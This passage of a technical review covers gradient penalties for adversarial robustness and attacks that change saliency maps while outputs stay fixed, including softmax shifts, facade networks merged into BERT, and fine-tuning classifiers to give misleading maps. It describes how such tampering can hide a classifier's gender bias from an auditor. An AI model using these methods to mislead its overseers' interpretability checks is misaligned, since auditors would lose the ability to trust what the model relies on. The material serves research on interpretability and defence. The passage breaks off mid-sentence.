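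Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for masking in several ways. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding attacks with other losses raised it by 0.08. PGD with 100 steps left 54% accuracy, close to the AutoAttack figure. Perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained network left 63.59%, so they were weaker than attacks using the network's own gradients. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the limit on perturbation size rose. By contrast, a Swin transformer trained with FGSM and a random start suffered catastrophic overfitting, and at one point had 52% accuracy under FGSM but less than 10% under PGD.

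The shape of the loss is also evidence against narrow bumps. On validation images, the average Euclidean length of the loss gradient was 28.7 for the ordinary network and 0.31 for both robust ones. Bumps around individual training images would not have flattened the loss at validation images. The greatest curvature at an image averaged about a million in the ordinary network, 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. The penalty does not directly constrain curvature, so training must have favoured a smoother solution by itself.

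In a further experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the network for ten more epochs with the penalty applied to images with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 4/255). Robust accuracy rose only from 51.66% to 52.04%. The extra training should have changed the network considerably if the loss had been flat only very close to clean images.

A mild gap between gradient and behaviour remains. The two robust networks had nearly the same gradient length and curvature at clean images. But along the path from an image to its adversarial counterpart, curvature and loss soon rose much more in the gradient-regularized network than in the other. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the gradient-regularized network overfits to clean examples. They measured curvature and loss on validation images, so any such overfitting must be to clean images in general rather than to particular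 training images.

The result also holds on a smaller dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an 18-layer network had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack with the gradient penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images was 77.74% with the penalty and 69.81% with adversarial training.

### Why smooth activations help

Earlier work had mostly penalised ReLU networks, with weaker results. The difference may come from how a ReLU network's gradient changes. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, write the linear map that such a network applies around one input as

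$$F=W_L\,\Sigma_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots\Sigma_1W_1 .$$

The $W$s are the network's weight matrices, and each $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The rows of $F$ are the logit-gradients. They stay constant until the input crosses a boundary where a unit switches on or off, and then they jump.

In a ReLU network, a gradient penalty at $x$ constrains only the linear piece that contains $x$. Double backpropagation can adjust the weights, but it treats the set of active units as fixed, so it gets no signal from a unit that is inactive at $x$ but would become active a short distance away.

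The function $f(x)=10\max(0,\,x-0.1)$ has zero slope at $x=0$, so a gradient penalty measured there is zero and does not reduce the factor of 10, although the output reaches 4 at $x=0.5$. If the ReLU is replaced with softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, a smooth function of similar shape, the slope at zero becomes 4.75, and lowering the penalty also lowers the output at 0.5.

The scale of the smoothing also matters. If the softplus bends a hundred times more sharply, its slope at zero drops to 0.0005, and the penalty is almost as insensitive as with a ReLU.

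Finlay and Oberman's theory leads to a similar conclusion. They consider an attacker who pays a cost of $\|\delta\|^2/(2s)$ for a perturbation $\delta$, so that a larger $s$ allows larger perturbations. If the curvature of the loss is at most $\beta$, then

$$\max_\delta\Big[L(x+\delta)-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2s}\Big]\;\le\;L(x)+\frac{s}{2(1-s\beta)}\,\|\nabla L(x)\|^2,$$

provided that $s\beta<1$. With $s=0.1$, the factor in front of the squared gradient is 0.056 for $\beta=1$ and 0.5 for $\beta=9$. From $\beta=10$ on there is no bound, however small the gradient. A ReLU network has no finite $\beta$, so the result never applies to it.

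Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect of the activation function in a pretrained ResNet-50. They replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU, which are smooth, and retrained it for three epochs to recover its accuracy. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with the gradient penalty or adversarial training. The table gives accuracy (%) on ImageNet.

| Training | Activation | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
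|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| Adversarial training | GeLU | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty but only one with adversarial training. With the penalty, the ReLU network's accuracy on clean images collapsed, which is not the failure that the argument about linear pieces would suggest. If the network had satisfied the penalty piece by piece, it should have kept its accuracy on clean images and lost it under attack.

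The ReLU network withstood the attack on 40% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 50% for the GeLU network. The two sets of images may differ in difficulty, but the figures suggest that the ReLU network's main problem was fitting the training objective at all. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this failure to the network's input gradient, which is not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce a penalty on it.

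Smooth networks could also fail to fit the objective, and their performance crashed if the learning rate started too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step size to each weight. The ReLU comparison tested only one penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might have given a better compromise.

Johnson and Rim's own method shows how far from an input a penalty computed from one linear piece can affect a network's behaviour. It penalises a ReLU network's response along a few sensitive directions, which it computes from the weights and the pattern of active units, without any input gradient. On MNIST, it matched adversarial training with 40 PGD steps for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's Euclidean length, and adversarial training with three steps for perturbations of up to 2%. It fell behind beyond each limit, as one would expect once perturbations leave the linear piece.

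A penalty can also reach further without smooth activations. Finlay and Oberman's networks used ReLUs, but their finite-difference penalty can detect a change of slope within the step. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, a 2026 paper, studies a related property, how much gradient-based saliency maps change under attack. In its experiments, a method called ICR ranked best overall, and every activation function tested could give competitive results.

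### Penalising the change in the gradient

Another approach is to penalise curvature itself. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) observed that adversarial training sharply reduces the curvature of the loss. To test whether the lower curvature causes the gain in robustness or only accompanies it, they trained networks for low curvature without adversarial examples.

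Their analysis treats the loss near an image as quadratic. Let $g$ be the loss-gradient, $\nu$ the largest curvature in any direction, $u$ the direction in which it occurs, and $c$ the rise in loss needed to cause an error. Their lower limit on the smallest harmful perturbation $r^*$ has the same form as the safe radius of Weng and colleagues. Their upper limit is

$$\|r^*\|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{(g\cdot u)^2+2\nu c}-|g\cdot u|}{\nu}.$$

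High curvature therefore makes a network vulnerable however small its gradient is, because the right-hand side never exceeds $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$. With $c=1$ and $\nu=100$, a perturbation of length about 0.14 is enough even if the gradient is zero.

Their regularizer, CURE, penalises the change in the gradient over a finite step:

$$\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\|},$$

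where $h$ is the length of the step and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Checking the curvature in every direction would take too long, so CURE checks only along the sign of the gradient. This is a reasonable choice because the gradient tends to point towards high curvature. Its average cosine with the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

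The finite step also makes CURE usable on ReLU networks. The exact curvature of a ReLU network's logits is zero inside each linear piece, so penalising it would have no effect, but a finite step can cross into other pieces.

After 20 epochs of CURE on CIFAR-10, a pretrained wide residual network classified 41.4% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, up from zero. Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% for adversarial training. CURE's accuracy fell only to 41.1% under 100-step PGD and was 44.5% under the gradient-free SPSA attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the robustness was real and that low curvature was an important cause of it.

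### Penalising the error of the linear approximation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the gap between the gradient's prediction and the actual loss. They define

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big| ,$$

the largest error of the linear approximation within the size limit. It follows directly that no perturbation $\delta$ within the limit can change the loss by more than $|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma(\epsilon,x)$. Their local linearity regularizer (LLR) penalises both terms. A short search by gradient steps finds the perturbation with the largest error, and training minimises

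$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big| ,$$

where $\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$ is the perturbation that the search found, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strengths of the two penalties.

Most of the robustness comes from the first penalty. Removing the second lowered robust accuracy only from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10, though it fell from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues derive an approximate limit on the gradient from $\gamma$, but a simpler argument shows why good linearity restricts the gradient. The cross-entropy loss cannot be negative. If it is low at $x$ and nearly linear around $x$, it cannot rise steeply in any direction, because it would then fall below zero in the opposite direction. More exactly, $|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)|\le L(x)+\gamma(\epsilon,x)$.

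Suppose that the loss at an image is 0.1, that the gradient predicts a rise of at most 0.3 for any perturbation within the limit, and that the actual loss differs from this prediction by at most $\gamma = 0.2$. The loss can then reach at most 0.6, so the correct class keeps a probability of at least about 0.55 and no perturbation within the limit causes an error. A small gradient alone does not guarantee this, because even a gradient of zero puts no limit on $\gamma$.

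LLR can also work with a search too weak for ordinary adversarial training. With two search steps on CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced a masked network with 0% robust accuracy under the strongest attack, while the linearity penalty alone reached 44.5%. With one step, the linearity penalty reached only 1.6%. The penalty depends on finding where the linear approximation fails, and too short a search can miss those places.

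On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two search steps had 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. LLR took 7 hours to train, and adversarial training took 36. At 16/255, the two had similar robust accuracy (6.1% for LLR and 6.3% for adversarial training), but LLR's accuracy on clean images was 13 points lower.

Qin and colleagues used softplus because their method assumes a smooth loss. They also retrained CURE with softplus, and it reached 45.43% robust accuracy, compared with 37.57% for the published network. They attribute such improvements largely to a better learning-rate schedule, so it is unclear how much softplus contributed.

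Croce and Hein later tested both methods with AutoAttack. The robust accuracy of CURE's two published models fell from 41.4% to 38.5% and from 36.3% to 33.7%. LLR's was almost unchanged, at 52.81% reported and 52.84% measured. Eight of the 49 networks in the same set lost more than 30 points. Masking therefore explains at most a small part of the robustness reported for CURE and LLR.

### Three readings of a weak result

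A gradient-regularized network may lack robustness because it masked its gradients, because the penalty was too weak, or because it could not fit the objective, and these causes have different observable effects.

When a network masks its gradients, different attacks give different estimates of its robustness. The Swin transformer, the network trained with CURE, and the weak networks with Jacobian regularization in Gomes's benchmark showed no such discrepancy.

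If the penalty is too weak, gradients at the data remain large and a higher weight should help. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 fit this explanation, since raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the error from 70.4% to 58.7%. Their exact penalty may be another example, because it barely changed the gradients and so was hardly satisfied, even superficially.

A higher penalty weight makes results worse if the network cannot fit the objective. The ReLU version of ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy on clean images, and Ross and Doshi-Velez saw something similar at their highest penalty strengths, where accuracy on normal and adversarial images became equal. A small gap between clean and robust accuracy is therefore a poor sign of success by itself, because a network that predicts the same class for every image has no gap.

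## Changing a saliency map while the outputs stay the same

Training on input gradients assumes that they are closely tied to a network's outputs. One way to test this is to change a saliency map while keeping the outputs the same. An attacker can do this by slightly altering the input, which shows how fast the gradient varies around a point, or by altering the network, which shows how far the outputs determine the gradient. The second method matters more here because gradient regularizers also alter the network.

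### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for perturbations that change a map as much as possible but leave the predicted class alone:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with the same predicted class at } x \text{ and } x+\delta .$$

Here $I$ is the saliency map, scaled so that its entries sum to 1, and $D$ measures how much two maps differ. One version of the attack lowers the importance of the pixels that ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrates importance in a chosen region. In one example, the attack shifted importance from a truck in a photograph to a cloud above it, and the network still recognised the truck.

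They tested the first two versions on SqueezeNet, a small classifier, using 512 ImageNet photographs. Even random noise of 8 brightness levels per pixel left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. Two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 pixel image would share about 2%. Deliberate attacks changed the maps far more, with little effect on the network's confidence.

To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and changes the output by $\nabla f\cdot\delta$. Some perturbations change the gradient a lot but the output very little. On CIFAR-10, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changed the saliency map most was typically nearly perpendicular to the one that changed the prediction most.

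For example, a ReLU network can compute the larger of two inputs as $x_2+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$. At $(0.501,\,0.5)$ the output is 0.501 and the gradient is $(1,0)$. At $(0.5,\,0.501)$, a distance of 0.0014 away, the output is still 0.501 but the gradient is $(0,1)$, so all the importance has moved from the first input to the second.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that both maps are correct in such cases. Each describes how the network responds to infinitesimal changes at its own input, and that response differs sharply between the two inputs. Their attacks therefore show that an accurate map of the gradient at one input may not hold even a short distance away.

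### Matching a chosen map, and the effect of smoothing

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map match a target $h^t$ of their choice. They used gradient descent to find an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the saliency map, $f$ the network's output and $\gamma$ the weight given to keeping the output constant. For each of six types of map, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs so that the map resembled that of another, randomly chosen photograph. The network's predicted class never changed, and its output typically moved by about 0.001.

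The search needs to know how the gradient changes with the input, but inside a linear piece of a ReLU network it does not change at all. Both groups therefore replaced ReLU during the search with

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x}),$$

which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows, and then tested the altered images on the original network.

For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on the manipulation. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $x$ and $x'$ have the same output. If the gradient's length stays above some positive minimum nearby, then

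$$\|n(x)-n(x')\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(x,x')\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d(x,x').$$

Here $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along the surface where the output is constant, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of that surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. The limit grows with $\beta$, so it is not useful for a ReLU network.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says both papers show that the change in the map can be arbitrarily large. That cannot be true of a fixed network, which has a finite number of linear pieces and so a finite number of gradients.

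The bound suggests computing the map with a small $\beta$ as a defence, while leaving the classifier unchanged. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, a $\beta$ of around 1 largely restored the original maps. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also less successful. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

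However, a smoothed map describes a different function. With $\beta=1$, the gradient in the two-input example is close to $(0.5,\,0.5)$ at both points, so the map is stable, but the smoothed function returns 1.19 where the original returns 0.501.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (May 2026) measured how much this matters in trained networks. Its sensitivity score, which can be at most 2, is based on the greatest distance an attack can create between two maps, each scaled to length 1, minus a penalty for any change in the log-probabilities. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

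| Training | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 0.61 |
| Softplus replaces ReLU after training | 10 | 0.00 |
| Softplus from the start | 75 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 |
| Penalty on the squared loss-gradient | 84 | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83 | 0.10 |

Replacing the activation after training gave perfectly stable maps, but of a network whose predictions were no better than guessing. A smoothed map may therefore reveal little about the classifier that makes the predictions. Training with softplus from the start avoids this problem, because the map and the predictions then come from the same function.

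The gradient penalty in the table is the one Ross and Doshi-Velez used, although the 2026 paper calls it curvature regularization. It stabilised the direction of the gradient across finite perturbations. A network that was flat only at its training points would not have shown this stability. A large learning rate worked as well with about a quarter of the compute. The paper proves, under idealised assumptions, that larger learning rates lead to solutions with lower input curvature. The benefit did not extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights, because the softmax that normalises those weights limits how stable they can be.

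Attackers can also manipulate maps that don't use gradients. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and its maps, which score each image patch by its similarity to a phrase. On ImageNet, the most important patches before and after the attack overlapped by 45% to 55%, and no probability changed by more than 0.004. The attack changed the maps less on Flickr30k, another set of photographs, where the overlap was 73% to 87%.

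### The softmax shift

For someone who can change the network, Srinivas and Fleuret found a much simpler method. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, so that $\tilde z_k=z_k+g$. Every exponential in the softmax then gains the same factor, which cancels:

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{g}\,e^{z_j}}=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}=p_k .$$

Both networks give the same probabilities at every input, so no input perturbation of any size can make their probabilities differ. But the gradient of every logit has changed by $\nabla g$.

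A classifier has two classes with logits $z_1=3x_1$ and $z_2=x_1$. Adding $g=5x_2-3x_1$ to both logits changes them to $5x_2$ and $5x_2-2x_1$. The saliency map of the first logit now shows only $x_2$, although the probabilities still depend only on $x_1$.

Choosing $g=T-z_c$ replaces the logit of one class $c$ with any function $T$, but the differences between logits stay the same, so $T$ also determines the maps of all the other classes.

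The following extreme case is our own. Subtract the largest logit from all of them:

$$\tilde z_k(x)=z_k(x)-\max_j z_j(x).$$

Subtracting the largest logit from every logit makes the top logit 0 at every input. Its gradient is then zero everywhere except on the decision boundaries, where two logits tie for the largest. The softmax outputs stay the same at every input, and most software already performs this subtraction inside the softmax to avoid numerical overflow.

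The subtraction would reduce a penalty on the top logit's gradient to zero without changing the class probabilities. The network would satisfy the penalty only superficially at every step size, so measuring the top logit at more points or over longer steps would not reveal the subtraction. Unlike a bump or a staircase, it adds no curvature to the probabilities.

### Which gradient to penalise

A softmax shift leaves the gradients of the loss, the probabilities and the log-probabilities unchanged. In the loss-gradient, $\nabla g$ cancels out because the weights $p_k-t_k$ that combine the logit-gradients add up to zero. The mask penalty of Ross and colleagues uses log-probabilities, so a network cannot satisfy it with a softmax shift. The 2026 paper on implicit regularization also computes its maps from log-probabilities, but mainly because they connect directly to the training loss.

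However, scaling up the logits still shrinks the loss-gradient. The gradient of a difference between two logits avoids both problems, because the shift cancels out and scaling up the logits makes this gradient longer. Its length still has to be compared with the margin, since scaling the logits down shrinks both.

Another option is to penalise the logit-gradients of all classes together, as Jakubovitz and Giryes do. The best a shift can then do is subtract the average logit, which leaves

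$$\min_{\nabla g}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\nabla z_k+\nabla g\|^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i<j}\|\nabla z_i-\nabla z_j\|^2 .$$

In the two-class example, a shift can reduce a penalty on the top logit from 9 to 0, but it can reduce a penalty on both logits only from 10 to 2. The remaining penalty depends only on differences between the logits, which affect the probabilities.

### Facade networks in language models

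Loss-gradients can be manipulated in other ways. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small "facade" network to give every class about the same score while having large gradients on chosen words. They added its outputs to those of an ordinary language classifier. The combined model makes the ordinary classifier's predictions, but most of its gradient comes from the facade.

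The facade's training loss is

$$-\lambda\sum_{j\in A}a_j-\mathbb{H}(p_{\text{facade}}),$$

where $a_j$ is the share of importance that falls on word $j$, $A$ is the set of chosen words, and $\mathbb{H}$ is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1,000. They also merged the two networks layer by layer, so that the result runs as a single larger network.

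They tested BERT, a widely used language model, on four tasks. A facade that highlighted the first word changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. With a facade that highlighted common words such as "the", the merged sentiment classifier gave the same answer as the original 99% of the time, and the merged classifier for judging whether one sentence follows from another did so 98% of the time. Question answering was affected more, with exact answers falling from 77.0% to 73.4%.

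The next table shows the percentage of cases in which the first word received the highest importance. Integrated gradients, the third type of map, averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input (here all zeros) to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs.

| Task | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
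| Sentiment | Original | 8.3 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| Sentiment | Merged | 99.5 | 98.3 | 2.8 |
| Sentiment | Merged, original regularized | 99.7 | 98.9 | 47.8 |
| Sentence inference | Original | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Sentence inference | Merged | 98.3 | 97.1 | 2.5 |
| Sentence inference | Merged, original regularized | 99.4 | 98.2 | 5.6 |
| Question answering | Original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Question answering | Merged | 49.0 | 62.7 | 5.6 |
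| Profession from a biography | Original | 5.8 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Profession from a biography | Merged | 97.4 | 87.9 | 2.9 |

Wang and colleagues computed these maps from the gradient of the loss, so a softmax shift cannot explain the results. The facade must give nearly equal scores on real sentences, but those scores must change sharply when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. Such changes never occur in real sentences because text uses only the fixed representations of actual words.

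They attribute the resistance of integrated gradients to implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs get the same map. But the plain gradient has this property too, so the averaging is a more likely reason. A steep slope at the input has little effect on an average over the whole path, and a facade whose output barely changes along the path adds almost nothing to the total importance. Integrated gradients was also the hardest to manipulate of the three methods that Ghorbani and colleagues attacked by altering the input.

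This resistance weakened when Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the original classifier with a gradient penalty to keep its gradients from competing with the facade's. Integrated gradients then ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentences on the sentiment task.

They also showed how someone could hide a bias from an auditor. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians, using biographies with few female surgeons and few male physicians. In the original network, the plain gradient gave pronouns such as "he" and "her" 15% more importance than the average word. After merging, it gave them 56% less. Integrated gradients still exposed the bias, giving pronouns 43% more importance than the average word before merging and 54% more after.

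### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, another popular method, starts from the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values. It therefore uses gradients with respect to internal activations rather than the input.

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) altered an ImageNet classifier in four ways, and its accuracy stayed between 71.592% and 71.594%. Their simplest alteration adds a feature map with a large constant value, connects it to the next layer with large weights, and cancels its contribution with a bias. Grad-CAM then returns the same flat saliency map for every image. The classifier's input gradient does not change, because the added feature map does not depend on the input. A second version makes Grad-CAM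 return a smiley face for every image.

The other two alterations add a branch to the network, so that the false map can depend on the image. One of them changes Grad-CAM's maps only when a certain sticker appears in the image, which makes the tampering hard to notice. To give the branch a large gradient, Viering and colleagues add a sawtooth function with a very steep slope to every class score, and they keep its height to only 0.01 to limit the change in the scores. Because every score receives the same amount, this is also a softmax shift, so even a tall sawtooth would leave the probabilities unchanged.

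In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) applied the shift to Grad-CAM. They took a VGG19 image classifier, summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted that corner, whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

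### Logits as an implicit density

If logit-gradients can be almost anything, it is puzzling that the logit maps of ordinary networks tend to highlight the object in the picture. Writing the logit as $z_k=\log p_k+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ makes the puzzle sharper:

$$\nabla z_k=\nabla\log p_k+\nabla\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The first term describes the classification, and a shift affects only the second. When a network is very confident, the first term is close to zero for the predicted class, so the map consists almost entirely of the second term, which a shift can change.

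Srinivas and Fleuret propose that this second part carries information about the data. They treat $e^{z_k(x)}$ as an unnormalised probability density of images of class $k$. Moving an image along the logit-gradient then makes it more typical of the class under this density. They suggest that saliency maps look meaningful when this implicit density resembles that of real images.

To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One network's loss included a score-matching term, which fits the gradient of the implicit log-density to the data. Another's included a term designed to worsen that fit, and a third's included a penalty on gradient length. They then generated images by following each network's logit-gradients from random starting images, and classified the results with a separately trained network.

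| Training | Accuracy (%) | Generated images classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Gradient-length penalty | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| Score matching | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Worsened fit | 74.9 | 16.4 |

With other settings, score matching reached 85.6%, so its lower score than the gradient penalty is partly a matter of tuning.

Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least important with the image's average value. If the map is right, accuracy should barely fall. The gradient-regularized and score-matched networks did best, and the network with the worsened fit did worst. Because some networks may tolerate missing pixels better than others, Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test with the ordinary network as the classifier, using each network's maps to choose the pixels. The regularized network's maps predicted the ordinary network's behaviour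 better than the ordinary network's own maps did.

This is good evidence that a gradient penalty can make maps more useful. If the penalty acted on a logit-gradient, as the corresponding term in their score-matching objective does, the network could have satisfied it with a shift. But a shift alone would not have improved the choice of pixels, so training must have changed something else too. The second test is weaker evidence that a map reveals what its own network relies on, because a map from one network can describe another only through something they share, such as the object's position in the picture.

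The density explanation remains uncertain. The ordinary network assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its implicit density matched the data poorly in at least that respect. Srinivas and Fleuret do not know why ordinary training would make the implicit density match the data at all, but they suggest that gradient descent may itself keep input gradients small.

### Whether ordinary training has the same effect

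An adversary's success proves that networks with misleading maps exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. Viering and colleagues find it hard to rule out that this could happen by accident. Lerma and Lucas also consider it conceivable, because the original and altered networks have the same training loss. They add that further training would not undo the shift, since no error signal reaches the added term.

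The missing error signal also means that the classification loss does not push a network towards a shift. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) studies this symmetry in the last layer, which computes each logit from its own row of weights. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the logits equally and leaves the loss unchanged. The sum of the rows therefore keeps its initial value under gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

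If the initial weights are random and independent, this keeps the average logit small. With 1,000 classes, the average of the rows starts out about 3% as long as a single row. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, reduces this average further, but optimisers that scale each weight's update separately can let it drift.

This suggests a simpler answer to the puzzle about ordinary logit maps. If the average logit is almost constant, the gradient of any one logit is nearly the average gradient of its differences from the others. A shift cannot change those differences, so the map still depends on the probabilities.

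A penalty on a single logit's gradient would weaken this tie. Adding the same vector to every row of the last layer changes the penalty but not the classification loss, so double backpropagation would push the network towards such a shift. If the logit's gradient is smaller after training but the gradients of the logit differences are not, the network has reduced the penalty through a shift.

Directly rewarding other kinds of manipulation may not be enough to produce them without reducing accuracy. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues trained language classifiers directly to have misleading gradients, and accuracy fell noticeably. They avoided this drop by separately training a facade, the part of the model that produces the misleading gradients.

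## Networks that agree on the data and differ away from it

Training directly for misleading maps noticeably hurt the language classifiers of Wang and colleagues, but image classifiers can be trained this way with little loss of accuracy. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three pretrained ImageNet classifiers to give such maps, and accuracy usually fell by two points or less.

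### Fine-tuning a classifier to give misleading maps

Heo and colleagues added a penalty on the saliency map to the usual classification loss. In the simplest version, called location fooling, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p}\,\|h_i-m\|^2 ,$$

where $h_i$ is the map for image $i$, $p$ is the number of entries in the map, and $m$ is a mask that highlights the frame of the picture. This has the same form as a penalty with a target saliency map, but the target is deliberately wrong. Top-k fooling instead lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest in the original network, and center-mass fooling moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible from where it was.

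They applied each penalty to Grad-CAM and to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units that contributed. They counted a map as fooled when its penalty passed a threshold they chose by looking at examples. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of 10,000 validation images whose maps were fooled, followed by the network's accuracy (%).

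| Penalty | Map | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – / 72.4 | – / 76.1 | – / 74.4 |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 / 71.5 | 97.3 / 74.2 | 81.8 / 73.7 |
| Location | LRP | 87.5 / 71.8 | 83.2 / 73.0 | 26.6 / 72.5 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0 / 72.1 | 99.9 / 74.7 | 98.3 / 73.1 |
| Top-k | LRP | 96.3 / 71.6 | 61.5 / 73.7 | 53.8 / 72.3 |
| Center-mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 / 70.6 | 67.3 / 74.7 | 72.7 / 72.4 |
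| Center-mass | LRP | 99.9 / 70.4 | 63.3 / 73.4 | 51.9 / 72.8 |

A harder task was to swap the maps for "elephant" and "fire engine" in images that contained both. With LRP, this worked on about 95% of test images for VGG19 and a third for ResNet50, but on none for DenseNet121.

Fine-tuning might have changed what the networks relied on, in which case the new maps would be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this for one DenseNet121 by perturbing parts of each image in the order of importance given by a saliency map and measuring the effect on the prediction. When they used the original network's maps, the original and fine-tuned networks responded almost identically. The fine-tuned network's own maps picked out pixels that mattered less than randomly chosen ones. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the maps but barely changed the response to these large perturbations, which comes close to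 superficial satisfaction.

Adversarial training did not prevent the manipulation. A ResNet50 kept its accuracy under PGD while location fooling moved its Grad-CAM maps to the frame.

Most of these maps use gradients or relevance scores at a late layer, so they provide less evidence about input gradients. In another test, Heo and colleagues fine-tuned VGG19 to manipulate its plain gradient map, then examined the result with SmoothGrad. Making the SmoothGrad maps convincingly misleading lowered top-5 accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Heo and colleagues suggest that averaging gradients over several points makes manipulation harder.

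### A theorem about the directions that data leave free

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) explains why saliency maps can be changed with so little loss of accuracy. Training data constrain a classifier only where they lie, and most directions in input space lead away from them.

Their theorem assumes that the data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold $S$ in a $D$-dimensional input space, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. At each point, $d$ directions run along the manifold and the other $D-d$ are perpendicular to it. The theorem also assumes that the original classifier $g$ has bounded derivatives.

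Under these conditions, for any target map $h^t$ there is a second classifier $\tilde g$ that equals $g$ everywhere on $S$ and whose gradient there satisfies

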